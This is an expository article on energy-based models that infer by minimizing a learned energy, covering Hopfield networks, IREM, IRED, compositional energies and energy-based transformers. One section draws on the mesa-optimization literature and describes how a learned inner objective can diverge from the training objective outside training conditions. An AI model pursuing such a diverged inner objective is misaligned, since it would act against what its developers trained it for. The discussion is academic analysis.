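# Energy-based models that infer by minimizing a learned energy at test time

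## Prediction as the minimization of a learned energy

An energy-based model takes an input x and a candidate answer y and returns a single number, the energy E(x, y), which is low when y fits x and high when it does not. Making a prediction then requires searching the possible values of y for one with low energy. Most neural networks instead compute the answer directly. An image classifier, for example, passes x through a fixed sequence of layers, and the output of the last layer is the answer.

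One advantage of the search is that it can run longer on harder inputs, whereas a fixed stack of layers does the same amount of work every time. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) adapted the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to make predictions through this kind of search. They also argue that checking an answer is easier than generating one. For example, it is easier to check that a path leads out of a maze than to find one that does. That argument is strongest when the checker is exact. A learned energy is only an approximate checker, so minimizing it can lead to a wrong answer to which it wrongly assigns low energy.

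### The energy function and the search

The energy function is usually a neural network with adjustable weights, written θ. For a fixed input, one can picture the energy as a surface over all possible candidates, the energy landscape, with valleys at the answers that fit. The prediction is the lowest point:

ŷ = argmin over y of E(x, y)

How to find that point depends on what y is. If y is one of six labels, a program can compute six energies and take the smallest. Enumeration soon fails, though. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, list cases such as labelling every pixel of a microscope image or transcribing a handwritten sentence, where the set of candidates is astronomically large or infinite. When y is a vector of real numbers and the energy is differentiable, the standard method is gradient descent on the candidate itself:

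y ← y − α∇E(x, y)

Here ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to y, which points in the direction where a small change in y raises the energy fastest, and α is a small positive step size. Each application of the rule is called a minimization step.

Engineers also train networks by gradient descent, which is easy to confuse with descent at test time. Training adjusts the weights while the data stay fixed, whereas descent at test time adjusts the answer while the weights stay fixed. LeCun and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that inference minimizes an energy and learning minimizes a loss.

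Descent comes to rest at a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it, and nothing in the update rule reveals whether a deeper valley lies elsewhere. For this reason the starting point can decide the answer, as Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, stress. They also show how ordinary prediction fits into the picture. Take the energy

E(x, y) = ‖y − f(x)‖² / 2σ²

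where f is a standard network and σ a positive constant. The landscape is a single bowl with its bottom at f(x), and one evaluation of f finds the bottom without any search. A general energy can have other shapes, including several valleys for the same input. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, to take an example from LeCun and colleagues, and the words "the cat ate the" can continue with "mouse" or with "bird".

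### A worked example

Let E(x, y) = (y² − x)² and x = 4. This energy is simple enough to write down without any learning, and it has its two lowest points at the two square roots of 4. Its derivative with respect to y is 4y(y² − 4), so with α = 0.02 the update becomes

y ← y − 0.08 · y · (y² − 4)

At y = 1 the energy is 9 and the derivative is −12, so the first step raises y by 0.24. Starting from y = −1 gives the same values of y with the opposite sign.

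| Step | y, starting from 1 | y, starting from −1 | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 1.240 | −1.240 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 1.484 | −1.484 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.698 | −1.698 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.849 | −1.849 | 0.34 |

The descents approach 2 and −2 without extracting a square root. Each step only squares the candidate, compares the result with 4 and follows the slope. By contrast, a feedforward network might learn by squared error from data in which the answer to 4 is 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Its best single output is then the average, 0, which is not a root of 4 and has energy 16.

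The user can tell from the energy how far along the search is. An output of 1.849 has an energy of 0.34, and because 0 is attainable, the user knows the search is unfinished, which the output alone would not show. The energy can therefore be used to decide when to stop. If the search stops once the energy falls below 0.01, the descent from y = 1 takes seven steps and the descent from y = 1.9 takes two, so the amount of computation adjusts to the distance left to cover.

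This rule requires knowing that the lowest possible energy is 0, but the minimum of a learned energy is rarely known. LeCun and colleagues point out that under the usual probabilistic loss only the differences between energies for the same x matter. The minimum energy may then differ from one input to another, and a value of 0.34 means little without the energies of other candidates. A more cautious rule is to stop when the energy no longer falls. This can also fail here, because the derivative is zero at y = 0. A search that starts there never moves, though even the slightest change in y would send it towards a root. Adding a little random noise to each minimization step, known as Langevin noise, moves the search off this point and lets it explore more of the energy landscape.

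Starting the search from several points can find more of the minima. In the example, this finds both roots, but their energies are both 0, so they can't be ranked by energy. If only the positive root is acceptable, the energy has to include that preference, for example through an added term 0.5 · (2 − y). The minimum of the right-hand valley then stays at about 0, while that of the left-hand valley rises to about 2. Descent from −1 still ends on the left because the slope there still leads that way, and only comparing the final energies shows that this answer is worse. Running several searches and keeping the candidate with the lowest energy is called lowest-energy selection. It can only be as good as the energy's ranking of the final candidates.

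Changing the step size α also in effect changes the predictor, even if the energy stays the same. Near y = 2, a step with α = 0.02 cuts the candidate's distance from 2 to about 36% of what it was. With α above 0.0625, the candidate overshoots 2 and lands farther away than it was before the step, so it does not settle there.

### Energies as probabilities

Many authors read an energy as an unnormalized probability. The Boltzmann distribution, also known as the Gibbs distribution, turns one into the other:

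p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = ∫ exp(−E(x, y′)) dy′

Low energy means high probability, and the normalizing constant Z(x), or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. In the square-root example, the density at y = 2 is e⁹, or about 8,100, times the density at y = 1. We can compute this ratio without Z because Z cancels. Prediction doesn't need Z either, because for a given input Z is the same for every candidate and cannot change which one has the lowest energy.

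Computing Z is the hard part. In his lecture slides *Energy-Based Models*, LeCun (2006) described the difficulty as "There are too many bad answers!" For a single real-valued y, a sum over a grid is enough, and LeCun and colleagues approximated one such integral with 20 evenly spaced points. The same spacing in ten dimensions would take 20¹⁰ points, roughly ten trillion, and even a small image has thousands of dimensions.

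Without the normalizing constant Z, energies are in arbitrary units, so the outputs of two separately trained models are not directly comparable. LeCun and colleagues regard conversion to normalized probabilities as the only consistent way to calibrate the outputs, but they recommend normalizing only when the application requires it. Steering a robot does not, because the correct action only needs to have the lowest energy. Dai and Du add that minimization gives a usable prediction rule even when the normalizing integral diverges and no probability distribution exists, as long as the energy has a minimum.

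### Two ways to train an energy

The square-root energy was specified in advance, but a learned energy starts out arbitrary, and training has to shape it so that its minima are at the correct answers. Simply lowering the energy of every correct answer in the training set can fail completely.

LeCun and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial task, learning Y = X² from 200 examples. In their simplest design, a network G computed a number from X, and the energy was the distance |G(X) − Y|. For any X, this energy is a V-shaped function of Y with fixed slopes, so moving its minimum to the right answer automatically raises the energy of the others, and the method worked. They then passed X through one network and Y through another, and used the distance between the two ten-dimensional outputs as the energy. This design allowed a degenerate solution in which both networks ignore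 their inputs and output the same vector, and training converged to it. The energy became essentially zero everywhere, which minimizes the training loss but doesn't distinguish the correct Y for a given X from any other.

Contrastive training prevents this collapse by lowering the energy on correct answers and raising it on wrong ones. In its maximum-likelihood form, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, for a training pair (x, y⁺), is

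∇θ E(x, y⁺) − average of ∇θ E(x, y) over y drawn from p(y | x)

Gradient descent on this loss lowers the energy of the correct answer and raises the energy of answers to which the model currently assigns high probability. LeCun and colleagues found that this loss repaired the collapsed model, as did another loss that takes less computation. The second loss raises the energy of only the lowest-energy wrong answer, and only while that energy is below a set margin. It needed energy gradients at 2 points per learning step instead of 20, plus the computation needed to find that wrong answer.

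Drawing y from p(y | x) is hard, so practical methods substitute wrong answers from another source. Dai and Du show that many training methods share the push-down, push-up form and differ mainly in that substitution. If the wrong answers all lie close to the data, training rarely reaches low-energy regions farther away, so spurious minima (low points that correspond to no correct answer) can survive there. Gladstone and colleagues also see a problem of scale, because contrastive training has to raise the energy across the whole volume of possible wrong answers, which grows exponentially with the dimension of y.

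Unrolled training does not require examples of wrong answers. It starts from an initial guess y₀, runs K minimization steps, measures the error of the result, for instance ‖y_K − y⁺‖², and backpropagates that error through all K steps to the weights. This shapes the energy indirectly, because the error is small only if minimizing the energy leads from the guess to the target. Dai and Du find the idea in end-to-end structured prediction energy networks, which predict many interdependent labels at once, and Gladstone and colleagues use it to train their transformers.

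The price is second derivatives. Every minimization step already contains a gradient of the energy, and to adjust a weight one must know how that gradient responds to the weight. Differentiating the update rule gives

dy_{k+1}/dθ = (I − α ∂²E/∂y²) · dy_k/dθ − α ∂²E/∂y∂θ

where I is the identity matrix. For a large network these matrices of second derivatives would be far too big to store. Backpropagation only needs their products with vectors, however, and Gladstone and colleagues note that the cost of such Hessian-vector products grows linearly with model size, as the cost of an ordinary gradient does.

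A one-weight version of the square-root energy, E(x, y) = (y² − θx)², illustrates the calculation. The correct weight is θ = 1. Suppose training uses a single gradient step of size α = 0.02 from y = 1, with x = 4 and target 2. The step reaches y = 1 + 0.08 · (4θ − 1). The derivative of this result with respect to θ is 0.32, which is −α times the mixed second derivative of the energy, −16. With θ = 1 the step reaches only 1.24, so training increases θ until it reaches 3.375, where the step reaches 2 and the training error is zero.

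But the energy is now wrong. Its positive minimum is at √13.5, about 3.67, and one more minimization step would move the candidate from 2 to 3.52. This is an extreme case because it uses a single step and a single weight, and training with more steps would leave less room for such an error. But unrolled training supervises the point reached after K steps, and nothing in the loss forces the minimum to be there too. Dai and Du warn more generally that training with a finite number of steps does not guarantee that a longer descent improves the prediction.

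### From Hopfield networks to the 2006 tutorial

Computing by letting an energy fall goes back to the physicist John Hopfield. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield described a memory made of simple neurons, each either on (V = 1) or off (V = 0), with symmetric connections of strength T between them. At random moments a neuron adds up the weighted states of the others, switching on if the sum is positive and off if it is negative. The energy of the whole network is

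E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j

and a change ΔV_i in one neuron alters it by −ΔV_i Σ T_ij V_j. A positive sum can only switch the neuron on and a negative sum can only switch it off, so no update ever raises the energy. The network has to come to rest in a local minimum.

Hopfield set those minima with a formula that strengthens the connection between two neurons for every stored pattern in which they agree and weakens it for every pattern in which they differ. A network that starts from a damaged pattern then tends to settle into the complete one. The network can store about 0.15 patterns per neuron before recall breaks down. In simulations with 30 neurons, 5 stored patterns and random starts, about 85% of runs ended in a stored memory, and 10% ended in unintended minima, which Hopfield called "stable states of no obvious meaning".

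Three years later, Hopfield and Tank (1985), in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, applied the same machinery to the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For ten cities they used a grid of 100 neurons, with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. They wrote the energy by hand, with penalty terms that vanish only when every row and every column contains exactly one active neuron, and a further term equal to the length of the tour. The neurons took continuous values between 0 and 1, so a city could be half-assigned to two positions until late in the computation.

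Of 20 starts, 16 ended in valid tours, and about half the trials found one of the two shortest among 181,440 possible tours. Restricting the search to fully on or fully off states produced tours little better than random, which suggests that the good results depended largely on the smooth path through the interior. A perfectly even start failed, however. Every tour has 20 equivalent descriptions, depending on the starting city and the direction of travel, and a symmetric start gives the network no way to settle on one. The paper compares this to a pencil balanced on its point, and the search stuck at y = 0 in the square-root example has the same problem. Adding random noise to the starting values allowed the network to settle on a tour.

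The balance between penalties and length also needed tuning, because too much weight on length produced invalid tours. With 30 cities, the parameters had to be chosen more carefully. The network commonly found tours shorter than 7 and occasionally shorter than 6, far better than the average of 12.5 for random tours but still well above the best known length of 4.26.

People chose the energy in these two systems, by formula or by hand, but the Boltzmann machine, developed in the same decade by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, learned it. The network's energy sets the probability of each pattern through the Boltzmann distribution, and training adjusts the connections to make the example patterns as probable as possible (ChemistryViews, 2024). Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks"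 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024).

In their tutorial, LeCun and colleagues described this work and much that followed it, including speech and handwriting recognizers, in a common framework. They treated the probabilistic interpretation as optional and analysed which losses produce a usable energy landscape and which allow it to collapse. Later designs mostly keep their separation of the energy, the procedure that minimizes it and the loss that shapes it, but use a much larger network as the energy.

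### A designed search with a learned objective

Machine learning models that run a search whenever they make a prediction are unusual, and AI safety researchers have a vocabulary for them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or similar elements for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Useful behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the search that found its shape.

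Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches over weights, and the loss it minimizes is the base objective. If the trained model runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective, or inner objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training found to work well on the training data. The two objectives can favor different behavior on other data. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red may learn to head for red things.

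Hubinger and colleagues worry mostly about searches that arise without anyone intending them. In a footnote they set apart systems such as TreeQN, a game-playing agent that is an optimizer "by design", and Universal Planning Networks, whose gradient descent is built in. In energy-based models, an engineer also writes the search's update rule and chooses its step size, but training determines the energy that the search minimizes. In the one-weight example, the base objective reached zero while the minimum of the energy lay at 3.67 instead of 2. The original definitions leave partly open whether a learned energy in such a model is an inner objective, with the same capacity to diverge from the base objective once the model leaves its training conditions.

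## IREM and IRED: solving puzzles by descent on an energy

In the one-weight example, a minimization step beyond those used in training ruined the answer. IREM and IRED gave the first clear evidence that further steps can also help, even on problems harder than any in the training data. Du, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced IREM in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, and Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) followed it with IRED in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*. Later systems have surpassed their scores. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) and *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) both report near-perfect accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles.

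### IREM: five steps in training, more at test time

IREM uses unrolled training with five minimization steps, starting from a candidate made of random numbers between −1 and 1. Du and colleagues made two changes to this basic method.

First, they backpropagated the error through the last step only. In the formula for dy_{k+1}/dθ given earlier, this drops the term that carries the influence of the weights on earlier steps and keeps −α ∂²E/∂y∂θ. On a shortest-path task, this cut memory use to about a third, and the error was 0.0274, compared with 0.0287 for full backpropagation.

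Second, they kept a replay buffer, a store of candidates produced by earlier searches, and started some of the training searches from there. These searches also had to finish at the correct answer, so the energy learned to keep a good candidate in place. In the one-weight example, a training search that restarted at 2 would have revealed the fault in the energy and moved the weight back towards its correct value. Without the buffer, the shortest-path error rose from 0.0287 to 0.0491.

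At test time the search runs until the energy has stopped changing for several steps, so the number of steps doesn't have to be fixed in advance. But some of the adaptation to difficulty was manual, because Du and colleagues retuned the step size at test time until the energy fell smoothly, and harder problems needed smaller steps.

IREM was tested on six tasks. Three used graphs, with up to 10 nodes in training and 15 in the harder test. The network had to copy the value of every edge, find which nodes are connected, or compute all shortest distances. The other three used lists of 400 numbers. The network had to add lists, fill in a matrix with half its entries missing, or invert a matrix. Harder versions of these tasks used larger numbers or matrices that are numerically more difficult to invert. The competitors, all of roughly the same size, were a feedforward network, the same kind of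 network applied repeatedly, a recurrent network, and a network that learns when to halt. The table gives the mean squared errors of IREM and the best competitor in each column.

| Task | IREM, ordinary | Best other, ordinary | IREM, harder | Best other, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge copy | 0.0019 | 0.3015 | 0.0019 | 0.3113 |
| Connected components | 0.1424 | 0.1794 | 0.2171 | 0.2766 |
| Shortest path | 0.0274 | 0.1233 | 0.0464 | 0.1083 |
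| Addition | 0.0003 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 | 0.1577 |
| Matrix completion | 0.0183 | 0.0203 | 0.2074 | 0.2102 |
| Matrix inverse | 0.0108 | 0.0109 | 0.2083 | 0.2123 |

IREM has the lowest error in every row, but the margins vary widely. On harder additions, its error is about a seventy-fifth of the best competitor's. On harder matrix inversions, its error is only 2% lower, and both methods' errors are roughly twenty times higher than on ordinary inversions, so this result hardly shows generalization to harder problems.

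Extra steps were part of the reason IREM generalized where it did. On shortest paths, steps beyond the five used in training kept improving results on graphs of up to 30 nodes, while a recurrent network trained the same way failed. In an image-denoising test, again after training with five steps, performance improved for up to 30 steps at a noise level of 65 and up to 100 steps at a level of 75, although both levels were higher than any in training. At level 75, IREM's restored images reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.43 decibels, compared with 18.62 for the best competing method. At level 45, which was in the training data, the methods performed almost equally well.

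Du and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause requires at least one of three variables to have the value stated for it. An energy that counts the violated clauses is quick to compute, but under a standard conjecture, any network that outputs a solution directly must do an exponential amount of work in the worst case. Finding the energy's minimum is just as hard, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the search would need a similar amount of computation. However, the energy makes it possible to train with a short, inexact search and run a longer one only at test time.

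An appendix adds an external memory, or scratchpad, to the method. The energy becomes E(x, y, z), where z is the memory vector, and every minimization step updates y and z together. The loss compares only y with the correct answer, so z can hold whatever intermediate results lower the error. No experiment in the paper isolates how much the memory helps.

The IREM paper reports three limits. IREM gained little on problems with low-dimensional outputs, such as parity, where the answer is whether a count is odd or even. It did poorly on discrete outputs because it searches over continuous values. Training also took a lot of computation, since even the shortened backpropagation has to pass through a gradient step.

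### IRED: from a smooth landscape to a sharp one

Du, Mao and Tenenbaum designed IRED to address the last two limits, along with a difficulty in the search itself. In a problem like 3-SAT, the energy landscape can be flat almost everywhere with steep holes at the solutions, so the gradient gives no useful direction for moving a candidate that is far from one. IRED learns ten landscapes for each problem instead of one, and searches them in order from smoothest to sharpest.

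Each landscape is a blurred picture of the correct answers. For a noise level σ_k between 0 and 1, the target is

exp(−E_k(x, y)) ∝ Σ N(y; √(1 − σ_k²) · y\*, σ_k² I)

where the sum runs over the correct answers y\* and N(y; m, σ² I) is a bell curve of width σ around the point m. The square-root problem, with its answers 2 and −2, illustrates the effect. At σ = 0.9 the two bell curves have their centers at ±0.87 and merge, so the landscape has a single valley at 0. At σ = 0.5 the centers lie at ±1.73 and there are two valleys. Dividing by √(1 − σ²) moves these back to ±2. A candidate that has come near 0 on the smooth landscape then descends to whichever side it happens to be on. The search finds the general region of the answers first and commits to one of them later.

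IRED does not use unrolled training. It takes a correct answer, shrinks it and adds random noise ε,

ỹ = √(1 − σ_k²) · y\* + σ_k ε

and trains the gradient of the energy to equal that noise, with the loss ‖∇E_k(x, ỹ) − ε‖². Since a minimization step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, it then removes some of the noise. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, learn from the same denoising task, usually with a network that outputs the noise estimate directly and has no energy. Each training example needs one energy gradient, so the error never has to travel back through a search.

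Correct gradients near the answer do not settle how deep its valley is compared with others farther away. A second loss therefore supervises the energy values themselves. It is a form of contrastive training, in which a corrupted answer serves as the wrong one and both answers receive the same noise:

L = −log [ exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻)) ]

Here E⁺ is the energy of the correct answer and E⁻ that of the corrupted one. The loss is 0.69 when the two are equal and falls to 0.05 when E⁻ is 3 units higher. For the matrix tasks, simple corruption produced wrong answers that were poor training examples, so IRED first ran two minimization steps on each corrupted answer to bring its errors closer to those that arise in a real search.

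To solve a problem, IRED starts from random noise and runs T minimization steps on the smoothest landscape. It rescales the result, uses it as the starting point on the next landscape, and continues this way through the sharpest. It accepts a step only if the energy falls. Because the step size is fixed within a landscape and the search adds no noise, the next attempt after a rejected step would be identical, so the candidate doesn't change again until the next landscape.

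In the published algorithm, the number of steps, T, is an input, and the user chooses a larger value for harder problems, although the paper describes IRED as adapting the number of steps to the difficulty of the problem. The check on the energy can end the useful part of a search early, but it cannot extend the search beyond T. The benefit of a larger T depends on the task. On harder matrix inversions, going from 10 to 40 steps lowered the error by about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063.

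### Sudoku and graph connectivity

The gain was much larger on Sudoku. The training puzzles had 31 to 42 of the 81 cells filled, and the harder test puzzles had only 17 to 34. In the connectivity task, the model receives a graph's edges and predicts which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. Training graphs had at most 12 nodes, with connected nodes at most 9 edges apart. The harder graphs had 18 nodes, with connected nodes up to 16 edges apart.

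| Method | Sudoku, ordinary | Sudoku, harder | Connectivity, ordinary | Connectivity, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% | 99.1% | 93.8% |
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Diffusion model | 66.1% | 10.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| SAT-Net | 98.3% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% | – | – |

SAT-Net contains a differentiable solver for logical constraints, and the recurrent relational network repeatedly passes messages between cells. Both do well on puzzles like those in training, where the relational network beats IRED. On the harder puzzles, IRED solves more than twice as many as any other method. The ordering is similar when the clues are images of handwritten digits. IRED scores 98.3% on ordinary boards and 46.6% on harder ones, while SAT-Net scores 63.2% and 0%.

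In an ablation on harder Sudoku boards, which differed from the training data, the largest gain came from taking several gradient descent steps per energy landscape instead of one. A version that updated its candidate with the noisy steps of a diffusion model solved 35.0% of these boards. Switching to plain gradient descent with one step per landscape raised this to 45.1%, taking several steps raised it to 59.7%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 62.1%. On ordinary puzzles, the three changes together raised the solve rate only from 97.0% to 99.4%, so the extra steps mattered most on the harder boards.

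The pattern was different in a path-planning task, where models trained on graphs of 15 nodes and were tested on graphs of 25. Switching to gradient descent slightly lowered accuracy on the larger graphs, from 80.4% to 79.1%. Taking several steps per landscape then raised it to 87.9%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 91.9%. IREM reached 88.4% and a diffusion model 46.9%. The test was lenient, however, because a plan counted as correct as long as its first move brought the traveler closer to the goal.

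Some of IRED's Sudoku failures came from the learned energy rather than the search. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum found invalid boards that the model gave a lower energy than the true solution. A better search would only find these spurious minima more reliably. An experimenter who has the true solution can tell the two kinds of failure apart by comparing its energy with the output's. The learned energy is wrong if the output has the lower energy, but if the true solution does, the search stopped short and more steps or more starts might help.

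An ordinary program solves Sudoku easily, and Hoover and colleagues warn against using such trivially solvable benchmarks to judge whether a reasoning method will scale. IRED's Sudoku experiment is better evidence of transfer from easy to hard puzzles than of general reasoning ability. The IRED paper acknowledges that specialized algorithms would probably be faster wherever the rules are known. It also notes that IRED needs many gradient steps and has no memory for intermediate results, and suggests better starting guesses to speed up the search.

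Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Warmed Energy-Based Reasoning*, added a store of past searches to IRED and started new searches from similar old ones. On graph reachability, they compared this with starting from constant, random and shuffled memories, because a stored answer can help merely by being closer than noise to a typical answer. On Sudoku, the method failed at retrieval because the keys used to look up similar puzzles were not good enough.

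### Adding up energies trained on small parts

IREM and IRED learn one energy for a whole problem, so a larger problem is unfamiliar as a whole even when each of its rules is familiar. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, instead trained an energy on a single rule and added up as many copies as a new problem requires:

E(x, y) = Σ_k E_θ(c_k, y_k)

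Here c_k is one constraint, such as a clause in 3-SAT, and y_k is the part of the answer it concerns. Training then has to cover each kind of constraint but not every combination. For K conditions with M values each, Dai and Du count K × M cases to cover with separate energies and M^K with a single model.

The sum is reliable if every satisfied constraint has the same low energy, but a learned energy achieves this only roughly. Suppose that breaking a clause adds 1 unit of energy, and that the energies of satisfied clauses vary by a few hundredths. In a problem with 91 clauses, an assignment that breaks one clause but scores 0.02 lower on each of the other 90 has a total energy 0.8 below that of an assignment that satisfies them all, so small errors can add up to a spurious minimum.

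The sum also has many local minima, so Oarga and Du replaced the single descent with a population of candidates, which they call particles. At each of 100 noise levels, their method, parallel energy minimization, copies low-energy particles and drops high-energy ones, adds noise to them all, and moves each one a step down the gradient. This shifts computation toward low-energy particles throughout the search, whereas lowest-energy selection compares separate searches only at the end.

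Oarga and Du's first task was to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They trained the energy on the eight rows of one solved board, using empty rows and rows with two queens as wrong answers, then applied it to every row, column and diagonal. This energy does not quite match the puzzle, because it penalizes empty diagonals and a valid board must have some. It still ranked boards correctly on average, with energies of about 131 for valid boards, 137 for boards with one misplaced queen, and 151 for random boards.

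With 1,024 particles, 97 of 100 attempts gave a valid board, compared with 41 for the best competing solver. The competitors also had only one solved board to learn from, which severely handicaps networks that must learn the whole task from examples. Success depended heavily on the number of particles, with 8 particles giving 9 valid boards and 128 giving 87. The search took 85 seconds for 25 boards, while the strongest competitor took about 8.

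Sharing information between particles seems to help more than the extra computation alone would. On a board with four queens, the best single-candidate sampler succeeded in 12% of attempts, while 8 particles succeeded in 99%. Perfect selection among eight independent attempts by that sampler would succeed only about 64% of the time.

For 3-SAT, the energy was trained on individual clauses and tested on 100 problems with 20 variables and 100 with 50. The method solved 91 of the smaller problems and 43 of the larger ones, while NSNet, the best competing neural solver, solved 58 and 37, so the lead shrank from 33 problems to 6. A formula is solved only if every clause is satisfied, and the failures on the larger problems were near misses. On average, 99.63% of the 218 clauses were satisfied, which means about 1.4 unsatisfied clauses per failed problem.

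To reach 91, Oarga and Du also fine-tuned the summed energy on solutions to complete problems, not just single clauses. Without this step it solved 57, about the same as NSNet. The contrastive loss contributed even more. Without it, the energy before fine-tuning solved 11 problems instead of 57, and valid boards on the eight-queens task dropped from 97 to 6. In IRED, the same kind of loss had added 2.4 percentage points on hard Sudoku. A likely reason for the difference is that summing energies requires trading constraints off against each other, which depends on the heights of the energies as well as their slopes.

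Graph coloring was the weakest result. The task is to color a graph's nodes with as few colors as possible so that no edge joins two nodes of the same color. The energy was trained on single edges. On most graphs it left fewer conflicts than the competing networks, for example 69 against 667 on a graph with 1,629 edges. However, it found no valid coloring for any of the 18 benchmark graphs, not even one with 11 nodes and 20 edges. The competing networks were also weak baselines. On a graph with 476 edges and seven colors, the method left 64 conflicts, while random coloring would leave about 68 on average.

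On 20 small crosswords, with an energy that scores a word against its clue, the method got 80.4% of letters and 50.5% of words right. Tree of Thoughts, which has a language model explore several partial solutions, got 78.0% of letters and 60.0% of words right. The method's higher letter score and lower word score again suggest that its search satisfies most constraints but misses a few.

A follow-up, *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026), addresses this difficulty by making each individual energy convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the combined energy has no local minimum above its lowest value and stays easy to descend. Convexity causes a problem when a puzzle has several solutions. If two different answers both have the lowest energy, so does every point on the line between them, including mixtures that are not valid answers. A further step therefore has to turn the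 minimum into a definite solution.

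## Energy-based transformers: design and training

IREM and IRED solved puzzles and matrix problems with small networks built for each task. Gladstone and colleagues wanted to know whether a similar search could work in pretraining, the stage in which a language or video model learns to predict the next piece of raw data. Their energy-based transformer (EBT) uses a transformer as the energy function. The input x is the context, such as the text so far, and y is a candidate for the next token (a word or a fragment of one), video frame or image.

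The decoder version processes text or video in order, as GPT does. In the bidirectional version, every part of the input can influence every other part, which suits tasks such as removing noise from an image.

### One prediction in language

No gradient step leads from the word "mouse" to the word "bird", so an EBT searches over probability distributions instead of words. Its candidate is a list of 50,277 real numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities by exponentiating every number and dividing by the total. A prediction then takes these steps:

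1. Fill the list with random numbers.
2. Convert the list to probabilities, and use them to mix the tokens' vectors into a single vector.
3. Feed the context and this vector to the transformer, which returns an energy.
4. Backpropagate from the energy to the list, and subtract α times the resulting gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A vocabulary of three words is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the context is "the cat ate the" and the right probabilities are 0.6 for "mouse", 0.4 for "bird" and 0 for "of". A convenient energy for this case is

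E = −0.6 · log p(mouse) − 0.4 · log p(bird)

The gradient for each number in the list is then the word's current probability minus its correct probability. The search below starts from the list (−0.5, 0.3, 0.8) with α = 4.

| Step | mouse | bird | of | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.72 |

The energy approaches its lower limit of 0.67 as the candidate approaches the right mixture. In a real EBT, nobody knows the right probabilities, so the transformer has to learn an energy that falls as the candidate approaches them.

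### Training the energy

Gladstone and colleagues use unrolled training. Each search takes N steps from random noise to an end point ŷ_N, and the loss is J(ŷ_N, y), where y is the true answer. For text, J is the cross-entropy used to train standard language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that ŷ_N gives to the actual next token. For video, J is a smoothed absolute error, and for image denoising it is the squared error. Backpropagating J through a minimization step requires the Hessian-vector products described earlier, so the program must record how it computed each energy gradient.

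The inference algorithm runs the same search and selects the candidate with the lowest energy. An EBT can do this for every token, whereas people using ordinary language models more often sample several complete answers and choose among them with a separate model.

The loss J depends only on where the search ends, so it does not make energies comparable between inputs. Gladstone and colleagues nevertheless found that energy rose with difficulty in trained models. In their example sentences, easy tokens such as "the" and "but" reached lower energies than "fox" or "problem". The loss does not guarantee this pattern for a new context.

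The paper describes two variants, named after the psychological distinction between fast (System 1) and deliberate (System 2) thinking. System 1 models, used for many of the pretraining results, compute the loss after every step and block the gradient between steps, so each step is trained separately to bring the candidate as close to the answer as possible. They also take the step number as an input, which allows the energy landscape to change between steps. System 2 models are closer to the search that motivates the design. They descend a single landscape and compute the loss only after the last step, so training can shape earlier steps to help later ones.

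### Keeping the true token hidden

During training, a GPT-style transformer predicts every token of a text in parallel. It combines information from different positions through an operation called attention, and a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. An EBT needs a more complicated mask because its candidate predictions are also inputs. In "the cat ate the mouse", the model needs both the true word "mouse", as context for whatever follows, and a candidate for the fifth position. If the candidate could attend to the true word, the network could compute the energy just by comparing the two, and it would learn to copy the true word.

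The decoder version therefore processes two sequences with the same weights, one of true tokens and one of candidates. Each true token attends to itself and to earlier true tokens. The candidate for the fifth position, for example, attends to the first four true tokens and itself. It does not attend to the other candidates, because the prediction would then depend on their random starting values.

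For N tokens, the attention scores of the candidates form a table with N rows and N + 1 columns. Row i holds the scores for true tokens 1 to i, followed by candidate i + 1's score with itself. An ordinary matrix multiplication cannot produce this table, since the last entry in each row belongs to a different candidate. The program multiplies candidates by true tokens, writes each candidate's score with itself into the diagonal just above the main diagonal, and then normalizes the rows. A simpler program joins the true tokens and candidates into one sequence of double length and masks the forbidden pairs, but takes about twice as much computation.

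### Three measures that shape the landscape

Training shapes the energy only at the points visited during its searches. If each search takes two or three steps, training could leave most of the energy landscape arbitrary. System 2 models use three measures to widen the region that training covers.

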